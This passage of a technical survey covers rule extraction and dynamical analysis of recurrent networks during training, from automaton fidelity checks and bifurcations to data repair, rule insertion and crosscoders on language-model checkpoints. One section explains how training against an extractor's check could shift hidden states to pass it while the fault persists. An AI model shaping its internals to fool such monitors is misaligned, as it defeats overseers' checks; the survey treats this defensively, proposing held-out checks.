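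A monitor could avoid this by labelling each hidden state with the network's own outputs on a fixed set of continuations. Low ambiguity would then mean that the clusters match the network's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct.

### A checking routine

Three checks apply to any extracted machine, whichever method produced it:

1. Measure fidelity separately at each string length, up to at least ten times the longest training string. If a machine and its network agree on 1,000 random strings of one length, they probably disagree on fewer than 0.3 per cent of all strings of that length. If fidelity falls as the strings get longer, the machine describes only the network's behaviour on short strings.
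2. Repeat the extraction with finer partitions and compare the minimised machines. If they keep growing, the network may not be a finite automaton. If they shrink and then settle, as for Tomita 5, the earlier partition was too coarse. For networks with many units, a researcher can increase K in k-means instead of refining a grid.
3. Search for counterexamples inside each region. Take the two hidden states in the region that are furthest apart, give both the same continuations and compare the outputs. Any difference proves that the region mixes states with different futures.

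The third check detects the stuck network's mistake quickly, because its two "odd" states share a cell on the coarse grid but give different outputs after one more 1. The L* method of Weiss and colleagues includes a similar search in the extraction.

When the checks disagree, they should be trusted in a strict order. A single counterexample outweighs any amount of agreement on random strings, because random strings may miss the cases where the machine is wrong. If the machine passes the first check but keeps growing in the second, it may still be a usable summary for strings up to the tested length, provided the monitor records that limit.

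### Fixed points, cycles and bifurcations

Kolen recommended analysing recurrent networks as dynamical systems, which means studying where their hidden states go rather than partitioning them into regions.

A fixed point for symbol x is a hidden state h* that doesn't change when the network reads x, so f(h*, x) = h*. It is stable if nearby hidden states move towards it as the network keeps reading x, and unstable if they move away. The hidden states that eventually reach a stable fixed point form its basin of attraction. A cycle is a set of hidden states that the network visits repeatedly in the same order. A bifurcation occurs when a small change in the weights causes a qualitative change in the network's dynamics, such as a stable fixed point appearing or vanishing.

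#### A one-neuron example

Consider a single hidden unit with one weight w and the rule h' = tanh(wh). Since tanh(0) = 0, 0 is always a fixed point. Near 0 the curve has slope w, so each step multiplies a small value of h by about w. If w is 0.9, the value shrinks, so 0 is stable. If w is 1.1, the value grows, so 0 is unstable. Because tanh levels off, a small positive value stops growing at about 0.50, where h = tanh(1.1h). By symmetry, −0.50 is also a stable point.

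| w | Slope at 0 | Stable fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | −0.50 and 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.86 and 0.86 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.96 and 0.96 |

As w rises past 1, the unit goes from one stable point to two. Below 1, the effect of its starting value gradually fades, while above 1 the unit keeps the sign of that value indefinitely, so it stores one bit.

This unit can compute parity if the symbol controls the sign of the weight. Suppose a 0 applies h' = tanh(1.5h), a 1 applies h' = tanh(−1.5h), the unit starts at −0.86, and any positive value counts as "odd". A 0 then leaves the unit where it is, and a 1 moves it from −0.86 to 0.86 or back. The unit has two stable fixed points under repeated 0s, one for each automaton state, and a stable cycle of length two under repeated 1s. Near these points each step shrinks an error to about 40 per cent of its size,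 so noise of 0.01 per step adds up to no more than about 0.02.

If the weight is 0.9 instead of 1.5, the sign of h is still correct after every symbol, so cutting the hidden space at 0 gives the same two-state machine. But the size of h falls from 0.86 to about 0.18 after 10 symbols and 0.007 after 40, when noise of 0.01 can reverse the answer. If training moved the weight from 0.9 to 1.5, the extracted machine and the accuracy on short strings would stay the same. Tracking the number of stable points would reveal that the network had become able to hold its answer on long strings, because that number would change.

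#### How a stable point can vanish

Bifurcations can also destroy a memory. Add a bias b to the unit, so that h' = tanh(2h + b). At b = 0.53 it still has a negative stable point, at about −0.74. As b increases, this point and a nearby unstable one move together, then meet and disappear at about 0.533 in a saddle-node bifurcation. At b = 0.54 the only fixed point left is at about 0.99. Changing b by 0.01 therefore moves the unit's long-run value from −0.74 to 0.99. The move takes around 30 steps, so tests on strings of 10 symbols would miss it.

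Training can cause such a change. In *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023) credit Doya (1992) with first pointing out that even a network with one sigmoid unit can pass through a saddle-node bifurcation as it learns. They say Doya showed that the abrupt change in behaviour at the bifurcation can make the loss jump, and can even make the desired output impossible to reach.

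### Following fixed points through training

The closest counterpart to repeated extraction is the work of Tiňo and colleagues, who tracked fixed points after every epoch. They trained a network with two recurrent units on a machine with four states, A to D. The symbol b moves the machine from A to B, from B to C and from C to D, while a leaves the state unchanged. Each state gives a different output on a. The training strings contained at most five a's in a row.

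A network that had fully learned this machine would need to be able to stay stably in each of the four states while reading a's. The network being trained at first had only one stable fixed point for a. After a bifurcation in epoch 59 it had two, and between epochs 138 and 321 it had three. In epoch 322 one of these merged with an unstable point and both disappeared, leaving stable points only for states A and D.

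The network nevertheless reproduced its training set perfectly. After b, its hidden state landed close to the border between the two basins of attraction, where it moved slowly. It stayed in the right area long enough to give the correct output for eight a's after b, and for ten after bb. With more a's, it drifted from B towards D's stable point, or from C towards A's. A machine extracted from short strings could therefore be correct even though the network would fail on longer ones. When Tiňo and colleagues used three recurrent units instead of two, bifurcations in epochs 53, 115 and 121 led to four stable points, and the network learned all four loops properly.

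#### Bifurcations and jumps in the loss

Earlier studies disagreed about whether bifurcations cause trouble in training. Eisenmann and colleagues cite one that found no link between bifurcations and jumps in performance, and another that found large gradients where bifurcations occur. They settled part of the question by proving a link for piecewise-linear networks, such as those with ReLU units.

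A single unit shows why the gradient can explode. Suppose the unit follows the rule z' = az + 1 while it is active. Its fixed point is then 1/(1 − a), which is 10 when a = 0.9, 100 when a = 0.99 and 1,000 when a = 0.999. The fixed point moves with a at a rate of 1/(1 − a)², which is 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 at those three values. As a approaches 1, the fixed point goes to infinity, and at a = 1 it no longer exists. Eisenmann and colleagues prove that the loss gradient grows without limit whenever a stable fixed point or cycle vanishes in this way. They also prove that the gradient falls to zero at another kind of bifurcation, in which a stable point or cycle reaches the border where a unit switches on or off and changes its character there.

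Eisenmann and colleagues also developed an algorithm, SCYFI, that finds fixed points and cycles exactly. It guesses which units are active, which turns the network's rule into a linear equation, and solves the equation. If the solution contradicts the guess, the algorithm corrects the guess and tries again. For example, suppose z' = 0.5 max(z, 0) + 1. If the unit is inactive, the solution is z = 1, but a unit with a positive value is active. The corrected guess gives z = 2, which is consistent, so 2 is a fixed point. A network with 20 ReLU units has about a million combinations of active and inactive units. SCYFI usually tried far fewer than an exhaustive search would, although Eisenmann and colleagues can guarantee this only under certain conditions.

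The same study used SCYFI on a network learning to imitate the voltage of a rodent brain cell. The network already produced realistic spikes when its loss suddenly jumped. SCYFI traced the jump to a bifurcation of the kind that makes gradients explode, after which the simulated voltage ran off towards minus infinity. The loss curve alone would not have shown this cause. The study also found that generalised teacher forcing, which mixes the network's hidden state with one inferred from the data during training, can prevent this kind of bifurcation.

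A monitor shouldn't treat every bifurcation as a fault, since learning often depends on them. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) studied a recurrent network that stores memories as stable states. It found that bifurcations create these memories but also cause false memories and catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning erases what was learned earlier.

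### When the network moves in loops

Fixed points can also mislead, particularly when a network depends on continual input. For example, the networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (October 2025) learned to turn random input into the kind of sequence that a hidden Markov model produces, so one might expect them to develop a stable point for each of the Markov model's hidden states.

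Without input, the trained networks' hidden state always settled at a single fixed point. With random input, it moved around closed orbits, slowly through regions that favoured particular outputs and quickly between them. The random input pushed the hidden state outwards while the recurrent weights pulled it back, and stronger noise widened the orbits.

During training, the network shifted from a single stable point, through instability, to these orbits, and this shift coincided with the loss falling again after a temporary rise. A monitor would have to track the network on typical input to detect the shift, because without input the network still settled to one point at the end of training.

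The number of slow regions also didn't match the number of unseen states. When the unseen states formed a chain, networks imitating longer chains changed how the output layer read positions along the orbit rather than adding slow regions to it. An automaton with one state per slow region would therefore have missed part of what the network had learned.

### Which description suits a monitor

An automaton is more useful when the network reads a small set of symbols, gives discrete outputs and passes the three checks. We can read the network's rule from it and find particular strings on which the rule fails. Fixed points and cycles alone don't provide this, because they leave out the output layer.

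Tracking fixed points is more useful than extracting a finite-state machine when the extracted machine keeps growing, when the inputs or outputs are continuous, or when the network has to remember something over spans much longer than its training strings. It is also better for explaining a sudden jump in the loss. For networks with ReLU units, SCYFI can locate the fixed points exactly. For other networks, a simple approximation is to start the network from many hidden states, feed it one symbol repeatedly and record where the hidden state ends up.

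If an automaton is available, a monitor can use it to choose long tests. A loop in the automaton means that reading a certain symbol leaves the state unchanged, so the network should also stay in that state however many times it reads the symbol. To test this, the monitor puts the network in the corresponding hidden state, feeds it the symbol 1,000 times, and checks along the way whether it still behaves as that state should. The monitor can test cycles through several states in the same way. Each loop or cycle needs only one long run, which can reveal failures that don't show up on short strings.

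Tiňo and colleagues did something similar with a seven-state machine in which the symbol a should leave every state unchanged. After 53 epochs their network performed well on short strings, but only three of the seven states were stable. State 3 began to behave like state 2 after five a's, and state 5 began to behave like state 1 after eight. State 1 lasted for 27 a's and state 2 for 40 before drifting to a fixed point that didn't correspond to any state of the machine.

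## Using extracted rules to stop, correct or redirect training

A machine extracted from a half-trained network can help people decide when to stop training, find the situations that cause mistakes and choose examples to add. It can also supply rules to write back into the weights. All these uses need the fidelity checks from the previous section, but an unfaithful machine does far more harm in some than in others.

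### Deciding when to stop

A simple stopping rule is to end training when the minimised machine has stayed the same over several checkpoints. Giles and colleagues treated the network and the rule extractor as one system for inferring a grammar. On that view, training can end once the extractor returns the right machine, even if the network still makes mistakes on long strings. Anyone who plans to use the network itself needs a stricter stopping rule.

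A wrong machine can also be stable. Wang and colleagues' machines for Tomita 5 made the same number of errors at four checkpoints in a row, which suggests that the machine didn't change. A rule that stopped training after four identical machines would have ended it just ten epochs before both the networks and their machines became perfect.

The network can also keep changing after the automaton extracted from it is correct. Merrill and Tsilivis found that redundant hidden states kept moving closer together after accuracy had reached 100 per cent, so stopping at that point may leave a network that is harder to check. It seems better to also wait until the number of states in the automaton before minimisation has levelled off.

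More training doesn't always help, though. The two-unit network that Tiňo and colleagues studied had three stable points for more than 180 epochs and then lost one. The easiest protection is to save the weights whenever the extracted machine passes its checks, train on for a while, and go back to the saved copy if a later machine is worse. Training should also have an epoch limit, because some machines never settle. Three of Blair and Pollack's networks still had no finite-state description after 10,000 epochs.

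A stable machine is sometimes a reason to change the training rather than end it. Suppose the stuck network, which outputs "odd" from the third 1 onward, is learning parity from strings of at most three symbols. It already answers all of them correctly, so more epochs on the same strings are unlikely to change it much. The machine can show that the network would also output "odd" for 1111, which has an even number of 1s, so the training set needs a string like that.

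### Tracing errors to a state

Jacobsson proposes a debugging method that starts by marking the states of the extracted machine that take part in errors. The table marks these states for the stuck network's faithful machine, using all 256 strings of eight symbols. Reading a 0 never changes this machine's state.

| State | 1s so far | Output | Next state on 1 | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
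| Z (start) | 0 | even | O | 0 of 1 |
| O | 1 | odd | T | 0 of 8 |
| T | 2 | even | M | 0 of 28 |
| M | 3 or more | odd | M | 99 of 219 |

Every error occurs in M. The shortest failing string is 1111, and its last 1 follows the transition from M back to M. If that transition led to T instead, the machine would compute parity on every string, so it accounts for all 99 errors.

On these strings the network takes 2,048 steps, and in 303 of them it reads a 1 in state M. Jacobsson's proposal would restrict the weight updates to those steps, about 15 per cent of the total. The thesis suggests this but doesn't test it. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so an update that corrects the step from M could spoil the steps from O and T, which training would no longer cover. Training on all the steps but counting the faulty ones more heavily would probably be safer.

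The result also depends on whether the researcher marks the network's errors or the extracted automaton's. Suppose a coarse grid returns the two-state parity automaton for the stuck network. This automaton makes no errors, so comparing its output with the right answers gives the researcher nothing to mark. If the researcher instead records the automaton's state each time the network makes an error, all 99 errors fall in "even", the final state for 128 of the strings. The automaton classifies those 128 strings correctly, but the network gets 77 per cent of them wrong, so the automaton can't be a faithful description of the network. Jacobsson compares an extractor built for accuracy to a medical instrument that describes a sick patient as healthy.

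Some transitions are too rare in the sample to judge. For these, Jacobsson suggests setting the network's hidden state to a point near the centre of the region and feeding it each possible input. A hidden state that the network has visited would be a better starting point, since there may be no string that leads to the centre.

### Adding the examples that are missing

The best-tested way to act on an extracted model is to change the training data. *RNNRepair* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses a model of the hidden states to find which training examples led to a mistake, then adds new examples and retrains the network.

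The method runs all the training examples through the network and clusters the hidden states. It adds clusters until, on average, most of the hidden states in each cluster lead to the same predicted class. An ordinary extracted machine records only where each transition leads, but this one also lists, for each of its states and each input, the training examples that passed through that combination.

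#### Repairing whole inputs

Xie and colleagues' test on handwritten digits used an LSTM with 100 hidden units that read each image one row at a time. They trained seven versions for different numbers of epochs and found 23 images that the versions commonly misclassified. The repair then worked as follows:

1. Find the training images whose paths through the states are most similar to the path of the failed image. Most of these have the label that the network wrongly gave.
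2. Take the similar images that have the right label, and rotate or shift them to make new ones.
3. Keep a new image only if its path is closer to the failed image's path than those of the wrongly influential images.
4. Add the new images to the training set and retrain.

This added 161 images. Xie and colleagues trained 50 networks on the extended set, 50 on the original set, and 50 on a set with 161 of the new images chosen at random:

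| Training set | Failed images corrected, on average | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.3 of 23 | 5.7% |
| With random additions | 4.3 of 23 | 18.7% |
| With selected additions | 11.7 of 23 | 50.9% |

The comparison with random additions shows that the model of the states helped to choose useful images. All 50 networks trained on the selected additions corrected the same five images, whereas with random additions no image was corrected every time. But the selection used the failed images, and the success rates count only those images, so they don't show whether the networks also got better on other difficult digits.

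The extracted model describes the network only roughly. A simple classifier given only each image's path through the states reached 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 98.45 per cent for the network. It reached 97.5 per cent when it was also given the network's prediction at every step and how often the network predicts each class in each state. Xie and colleagues treat the higher figure as evidence that the model matches the network closely, but two systems with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. A rough model does little harm here because the method uses it only to select examples whose labels are already known.

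#### Repairing a single step

Xie and colleagues also repair mistakes caused by a single word. In one sentence, the network's prediction was positive until it read "lulz", then changed to negative. The network had never read that word in that state during training. The method looks for words that the network read in the same state in fewer than five training examples, inserts them into training sentences with the right label, and retrains the network.

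They tested this on 23 misclassified comments from a data set of toxic comments and 115 misclassified film-review sentences. With 45 altered sentences, the repair corrected 82 per cent of the comments and 65 per cent of the review sentences, on average over ten runs. Inserting the words into randomly chosen sentences corrected 61 per cent of each group. Much of the benefit therefore came from adding the missing word, and the state model improved on that by choosing where to put it.

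The same count would reveal the stuck network's problem. If the training strings have at most three symbols, the network never reads a 1 in state M, so the count for that transition is zero. But the repair would fail, because it works only if inserting the missing input leaves the correct label unchanged. Adding one informal word to a sentence usually doesn't change its label, but adding a 1 to a string always reverses its parity, so every altered string would have the wrong label. For tasks like parity, someone has to work out the new labels.

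### Writing a rule into the weights

A researcher who already knows part of the rule can put it into the network before training. In *Inserting rules into recurrent neural networks*, Giles and Omlin explain that this is straightforward in second-order networks, where each rule corresponds directly to particular weights. Omlin and Giles (1994), in *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks with Sigmoid Discriminants*, give a full recipe. The network computes

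S_i(t+1) = σ(b_i + Σ_{j,k} W_ijk S_j(t) I_k(t)),

where S_i is the value of unit i, σ is the sigmoid function, and I_k is 1 if the current symbol is k and 0 otherwise. The recipe uses one unit for each automaton state, plus an output unit. The weight W_ijk then stands for moving from state j to state i on symbol k. To insert that transition, set W_ijk to a positive number H and W_jjk to −H, which switches on the new state and switches off the old one. If the transition leads back to the same state, only the +H is needed. Every bias is −H/2, so a unit stays off unless something switches it on.

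For parity, take H = 8, so the biases are −4. To keep the example small, the "odd" unit also serves as the output. The table gives the weights that apply when the network reads a 1, along with those for a wrong rule in which "odd" stays "odd":

| Transition on 1 | Parity | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| even to odd | +8 | +8 |
| even to even | −8 | −8 |
| odd to even | +8 | 0 |
| odd to odd | −8 | +8 |

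The network starts with "even" at 1 and "odd" at 0. With the parity weights, a 1 gives the odd unit a total input of −4 + 8 = 4 and the even unit −4 − 8 = −12. After the sigmoid, "odd" is at 0.98 and "even" is almost 0. A second 1 reverses them. On a 0, each state's weight to itself is +8 and the other weights are 0, so the network stays in the same state.

H must be large enough for the network to hold a state. While this network reads 0s, each unit follows x' = σ(H(x − 0.5)), which has a slope of H/4 at 0.5. Below H = 4, every value drifts to 0.5 and the network loses its state. Above 4, there are two stable points, one for "on" and one for "off". This is the same kind of bifurcation as in the one-neuron example.

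Omlin and Giles tested the recipe on random automata with 10, 100 and 1,000 states. Whatever the size of the automaton, the networks classified every test string of 1,000 symbols correctly once H was a little above 6. Omlin and Giles had calculated that the 100-state automaton would need an H of 13.8 in the worst case. They also constructed unusual automata that need a larger H as the number of states grows. They don't claim that ordinary training would find such stable weights.

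### Finding and changing a wrong rule

Inserted rules are a useful starting point because training can still change them. Omlin and Giles (1992), in *Training Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hints*, found that even weakly inserted rules seemed to cut training time by a factor of ten. Extracting rules after training shows which inserted rules survived. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, describe the same three steps of inserting, refining and extracting rules for networks built from existing knowledge.

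Suppose the researcher inserts the wrong rule from the table, so the network outputs "odd" for 11. Training on 11 with the label "even" lowers the weight from odd to odd, while training on 111 with the label "odd" tends to raise the weight from odd to even. If training succeeds, the extracted machine moves from "odd" to "even" on a 1, whereas the inserted machine stayed in "odd". Comparing their behaviour, as with two checkpoints, shows that 11 is the shortest string on which they differ. Running the network on 11 confirms that the rule has changed.

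In *Rule revision with recurrent neural networks*, Omlin and Giles use this comparison to detect wrong rules. They report that training preserves correct rules and corrects wrong ones. A related paper, *Extraction, Insertion and Refinement of Symbolic Rules in Dynamically Driven Recurrent Neural Networks*, also considers how inserted rules affect training and generalisation.

Training can correct an inserted rule only if the examples contradict it. For example, if a rule is wrong only for strings with more than one 1, and no training string has more than one, the rule fits the data perfectly and stays in the network. Comparing the inserted and extracted rules would then show no difference, which could easily look like confirmation that the rule is correct.

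A strongly inserted rule is also harder to correct. With H = 5, the odd unit is at 0.89 after the network reads 11 under the wrong rule, and the slope of the sigmoid there is 0.095. With H = 8, the unit is at 0.98 and the slope is only 0.020. Gradient descent therefore changes the stronger rule more slowly, and its weight also has to decrease by more. Strong insertion holds the rule's states well, but a researcher who is unsure of a rule should insert it weakly.

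### Repeating the cycle during training

In *Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing*, McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky repeatedly put rules back into a network while it was still learning. Their network, RuleNet, is not recurrent. It turns a string of four symbols into another string of four, using rules such as "if the first symbol belongs to one category and the third to another, swap the first two symbols". It has to learn both the categories and the rules.

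RuleNet starts with room for one rule and trains by gradient descent for 500 to 5,000 epochs. The algorithm then replaces the learned weights with the nearest set that corresponds exactly to a rule, makes room for another rule, and resumes training. It repeats this until the rules cover the whole training set. In one run with 200 examples, the rules developed like this:

| Epoch | Rules | Categories | Training examples covered |
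|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2 | 2 | 24.5% |
| 12,000 | 3 | 3 | 52% |
| 20,000 | 5 | 4 | 100% |

One of the two rules at epoch 8,000 kept the same form until the end of training, but the other had disappeared by epoch 12,000. Writing a rule into the weights therefore didn't stop later training from replacing it.

McMillan and colleagues ran RuleNet at least five times on each of 14 training sets. In nearly every run that covered its training set, the final rules were exactly the ones that had generated the examples, and the rest of those runs found equivalent rules. On four of the tasks, they compared RuleNet with a standard network and with a network of similar structure that was not pushed towards rules. All three fitted the training examples perfectly. On new examples, RuleNet was right every time, while the other two were right between 7 and 35 per cent of the time.

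The result is impressive, but the examples were generated by rules of exactly the kind that RuleNet can represent, and steering a network towards one kind of rule helps most when the correct solution is a rule of that kind. McMillan and colleagues also tested RuleNet on English sentences, where it had to work out, for instance, that "the boy" in "The boy broke the window" is the one who acts. Its six rules covered 97 per cent of the training sentences and handled 84 per cent of 1,307 test sentences correctly.

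Pan and colleagues' robot controller uses a looser version of the cycle. A second network corrects the machine's actions, so the robot can still act correctly when the machine is wrong.

In the 1990s Alquézar and Sanfeliu proposed active grammatical inference, in which a human teacher can inspect the extracted automaton and change its rules before training resumes. Jacobsson proposes automating the search for doubtful rules with an "Empirical Machine", an extractor that keeps collecting data where its best current model is weakest. This could find inputs worth adding to the training set, such as the "25.net" that Weiss and colleagues' email network wrongly accepted. A person who knows the task would still have to label them correctly.

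### When the machine is unfaithful

Feeding an unfaithful machine back into a network can make the network worse. For the stuck network, k-means with three clusters, run on strings of eight symbols, returned a machine that outputs "odd" from the first 1 onward. The network gets 39 per cent of those strings wrong, and the machine gets 50 per cent wrong. Writing the machine into the weights would replace the network's correct answer on the string 11 with a wrong one.

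An unfaithful machine can also improve the network by accident. With strings of seven symbols, the same method returned the parity automaton, and inserting it would correct the network's fault. Methods that keep only the most frequent transitions remove rare behaviour whether it is right or wrong. Feedback from a machine extracted this way will tend to help if the task has a simple rule and the network's rare transitions are mistakes, but if those transitions handle exceptions, it will erase what the network has learned about them.

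Extraction errors are a good reason to prefer adding examples to writing rules into the weights. If a supposed counterexample turns out to be an artifact of the extraction, adding it only gives the training set one more correctly labelled string, whereas writing a machine into the weights also writes in all its mistakes. Before inserting a machine, a researcher should run the current network on strings where the two disagree and find out which is right.

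### Training a network to pass the check

Even a faithful extractor can become less reliable once training depends on its results. Suppose a researcher extracts a machine using a grid with three intervals per unit, and penalises the stuck network whenever that machine differs from parity. This grid detects the fault because a cut at one third separates the hidden state after one 1, (0.9, 0.3), from the hidden state after three, (0.8, 0.4). Training could remove the penalty by making the network learn parity, but it could also do so by moving the second point to (0.8, 0.32), in the same cell as the first. The extractor would then return the parity automaton even though the network would still fail on 1111.

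The closest evidence that this can happen comes from the state-regularized LSTM of Wang, Lawrence and Niepert, which kept its count of open brackets in its cell state, which the extracted machine didn't capture. This shows that a network can learn to store what it needs outside the part the researcher has made readable. However, the network wasn't trained to pass a check, since its training didn't penalise the contents of the extracted machine.

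The problem can arise even without a penalty. Suppose a researcher discards every network whose extracted machine looks wrong and trains another. If one network in ten learns the right rule and the extractor misses one fault in ten, then out of 100 networks, 10 good ones and 9 faulty ones pass, so nearly half of those that pass are faulty. If nine networks in ten learned the right rule, the same extractor would pass 90 good networks and only 1 faulty one. Researchers therefore need to record how many networks they rejected, because a pass is much weaker evidence after many failures.

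A researcher can limit the damage by keeping some checks out of the training loop. One extraction method can guide training while another, with its own partition and strings, only tests the result. For example, a grid could supply the feedback and an L* search could look for counterexamples at the end. Any string added to the training set should be removed from the test set. If the researcher trains away a fault that the reserved check found, the next test needs a new check.

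## Monitoring larger recurrent networks and language models as they train

Most of the networks described so far learned small artificial languages with a known automaton, so researchers could check the extracted machines against it. Natural language has a large vocabulary and no agreed automaton to check against. A few researchers have drawn finite-state diagrams of recurrent networks trained on simple English, but most work on today's language models tracks individual features of their internal activity across checkpoints.

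### Early diagrams of networks trained on English

Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues (1998), in *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained small recurrent networks on 106 sentences from a first-year school reader. They replaced each word with one of ten categories, such as noun, verb or end of sentence, and the networks learned to predict the next category. A network with two hidden units got 51 per cent of the predictions right, and one with nine got 69 per cent.

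They extracted machines with 6 to 22 states from the larger network, using k-means and keeping only the most frequent transitions. The table compares some of these machines with the network and with simple models that predict from the last few categories. All scores are for the training text.

| Predictor | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Machine with 6 states | 43% |
| Last category only | 48% |
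| Machine with 8 states | 54% |
| Machine with 18 states | 60% |
| Last two categories | 62% |
| Network with nine hidden units | 69% |
| Last four categories | 76% |

The eight-state diagram is small enough to read. Three of its states follow a noun, at average positions of 3.1, 5.7 and 6.5 words into the sentence, so the network had learned to treat early and late nouns differently, which helps it predict when a sentence will end. The 18-state machine predicts better but has 62 transitions, and Schellhammer and colleagues describe a trade-off between readable machines and accurate ones. They didn't measure fidelity, but judging from the scores, the 18-state machine and the network must have disagreed on at least 9 per cent of the predictions.

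Wermter (2000), in *Knowledge Extraction from Transducer Neural Networks*, studied the order in which a network learns. The network had three hidden units and read the words of 15 sentences about making appointments, each word given as a basic category such as noun or preposition. It had to assign each word to a noun group, a verb group or a prepositional group. Wermter plotted the error for every word at several points in training:

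| Training examples seen | Words the network classified correctly |
|---|---|
| 100 | noun groups only, because it gave this answer for every word |
| 600 | all noun groups and verb groups |
| 3,000 | all but three words, which belonged to prepositional groups |
| 150,000 | all words |

Prepositional groups came last because they require memory. A noun belongs to a prepositional group in "in the next week" but to a noun group in "that is the Thursday", so the network has to keep track of whether it has read a preposition. An automaton needs only one state to give the same answer every time, and two to tell verbs from everything else. Only the later stages need states that store earlier words.

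The weights fit this account, since those that carry information from the previous step had only just begun to change after 600 examples. By the end of training, each group depended on several hidden units at once, and Wermter concluded that reading weights directly is too detailed for larger networks.

#### A network with 1,000 recurrent units

In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici applied CrySSMEx to a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicted the next word in sentences drawn from a 30-word vocabulary. In the training sentences, words for women and girls were always subjects and words for men and boys were always objects. The network still made grammatical predictions on 200 test sentences that reversed these roles, such as "boys that see girl like woman", and the researchers wanted to know how.

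They recorded only the class of the word that the network considered most likely: noun, singular verb, plural verb, "that" or end of sentence. The first useful machine had five states and showed that the network used a simple strategy of predicting "that" after almost any noun, which is always grammatical in this language. The next machine had seven states and also separated singular nouns from plural ones, a distinction the network needs to choose the right verb after "that".

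CrySSMEx kept splitting states for 38 rounds. The later machines were more accurate, but Jacobsson and colleagues found them very hard to read, even though they had at most about 50 states. With 30 possible input words, 50 states can have 1,500 transitions.

This network also shows why a monitor has to include the outputs. The connections among its 1,000 recurrent units were random and fixed, and training changed only the layers that took those units' activations as input. The hidden states for a given sentence were therefore identical at every checkpoint, even as the network learned the language.

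### Where whole machines break down

Vocabulary size is the most obvious obstacle. With 20,000 words, a machine with only 100 states has two million transitions, and L* would need at least one query for each. Replacing words with categories, as Schellhammer and colleagues did, makes the machine much smaller but hides any rule that depends on a particular word.

The outputs are also harder to compare. A language model gives a probability for every possible next word, and two hidden states almost never give exactly the same probabilities. Minimisation would merge almost no states unless the researcher first rounded the outputs. But rounding can hide learning between checkpoints. If one checkpoint gives the correct verb a probability of 0.4 and a later one gives it 0.9, a machine that records only the most likely word may be the same for both.

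Nested clauses cause a different problem. In "the boys that the girl sees like the dog", the network has to remember that "boys" is plural while it processes the clause about the girl. An automaton that can hold up to d unfinished nouns, each singular or plural, needs

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^d = 2^(d+1) − 1

states for this purpose alone. That is 15 states for three nouns and 2,047 for ten. A machine with a stack can use the same few rules at any depth. Recurrent networks can also count without having separate states. Wermter describes a network with two hidden units that learned strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, and whose hidden state moved along a spiral to and from a fixed point. Extraction would probably need another state for each extra a.

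Finally, nobody knows how many states English requires, so the number of extracted states can't show whether a network has finished learning. Fidelity is still measurable, but 20,000 words can form 3.2 × 10^21 strings of five words, so any test covers only a tiny share of them.

### Following an LSTM language model through training

Researchers can study when a network learns a particular kind of information without extracting a complete state machine from it. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, did this for a two-layer LSTM trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. The training set had 227 million words and a vocabulary of 20,000, and they examined the network after each of 50 epochs.

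They also trained separate LSTMs to predict only a label for the next word, such as its part of speech or the article it came from. They measured how strongly the language model's hidden states correlated with those of each labelling network, using a form of canonical correlation analysis. If the language model has learned about parts of speech, its hidden states should resemble those of a network trained only to predict them. Two language models that differed only in their starting weights reached a correlation of about 0.64, so this is roughly the highest score to expect.

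In the recurrent layers, the language model most resembled the part-of-speech network, and it learned part-of-speech information early. Topic information took longest to settle. The language model's correlation with the topic network was lower than its correlation with a network trained on randomly shuffled topic labels, and it rose gradually during training. Saphra and Lopez suggest that the model first discards the wider context that identifies a topic, then slowly learns to retain content words for longer.

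They also tried the more common method of training a classifier, or probe, to predict the labels from the language model's hidden states. The probes' results changed little throughout training, although the language model was improving. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can memorise the label for each word even if the network has learned little about grammar. Saphra and Lopez concluded that such probes are ineffective for studying how a network learns.

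A later study, *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), examined how LSTMs learn rules that link distant words. In experiments with artificial data, a network learned such a rule sooner if the words in between formed a familiar sequence that it could memorise, but the rule then failed to generalise to new settings. A monitor that tested the rule only with familiar sequences would therefore report success too early.

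### Following features across checkpoints

More recent work breaks a model's activity into many features, each ideally responding to one recognisable thing, such as plural nouns. A sparse autoencoder finds these features by learning to rebuild each activation vector from a small number of them. But autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint number their features arbitrarily, as k-means does with clusters, so the features are hard to match across checkpoints. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one list of features for all the checkpoints together.

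The two main studies of this kind used transformers. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) examined two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Training ran for 143,000 steps, and they chose 32 of the 154 published checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000.

#### How the crosscoder works

1. Run the same text through every checkpoint. For each token, meaning a word or piece of a word, record the activation vector a^θ from a middle layer, where θ stands for the checkpoint.
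2. Combine the vectors from all the checkpoints into one list of feature strengths, f = σ(Σ_θ W_enc^θ a^θ + b_enc). The function σ sets weak features to zero.
3. Rebuild each checkpoint's vector from this shared list, using a separate decoder for each checkpoint: â^θ = W_dec^θ f + b_dec^θ.
4. Train the encoder and decoders to make â^θ close to a^θ, with a penalty on the number and strength of active features.
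5. For each feature, compare the lengths of its decoder vectors at different checkpoints.

When a feature is active, it adds its decoder vector to the reconstructed activations. If a checkpoint hasn't learned the feature, adding anything would make the reconstruction worse and increase the penalty, so training shrinks the decoder vector for that checkpoint almost to zero.

For example, suppose a feature responds to plural nouns and has a strength of 2 for the word "teachers". The layer has only two units, and the feature's decoder vectors at three checkpoints are as follows:

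| Checkpoint | Decoder vector | Length | Added to the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 500 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Step 2,000 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (1.2, 0) |
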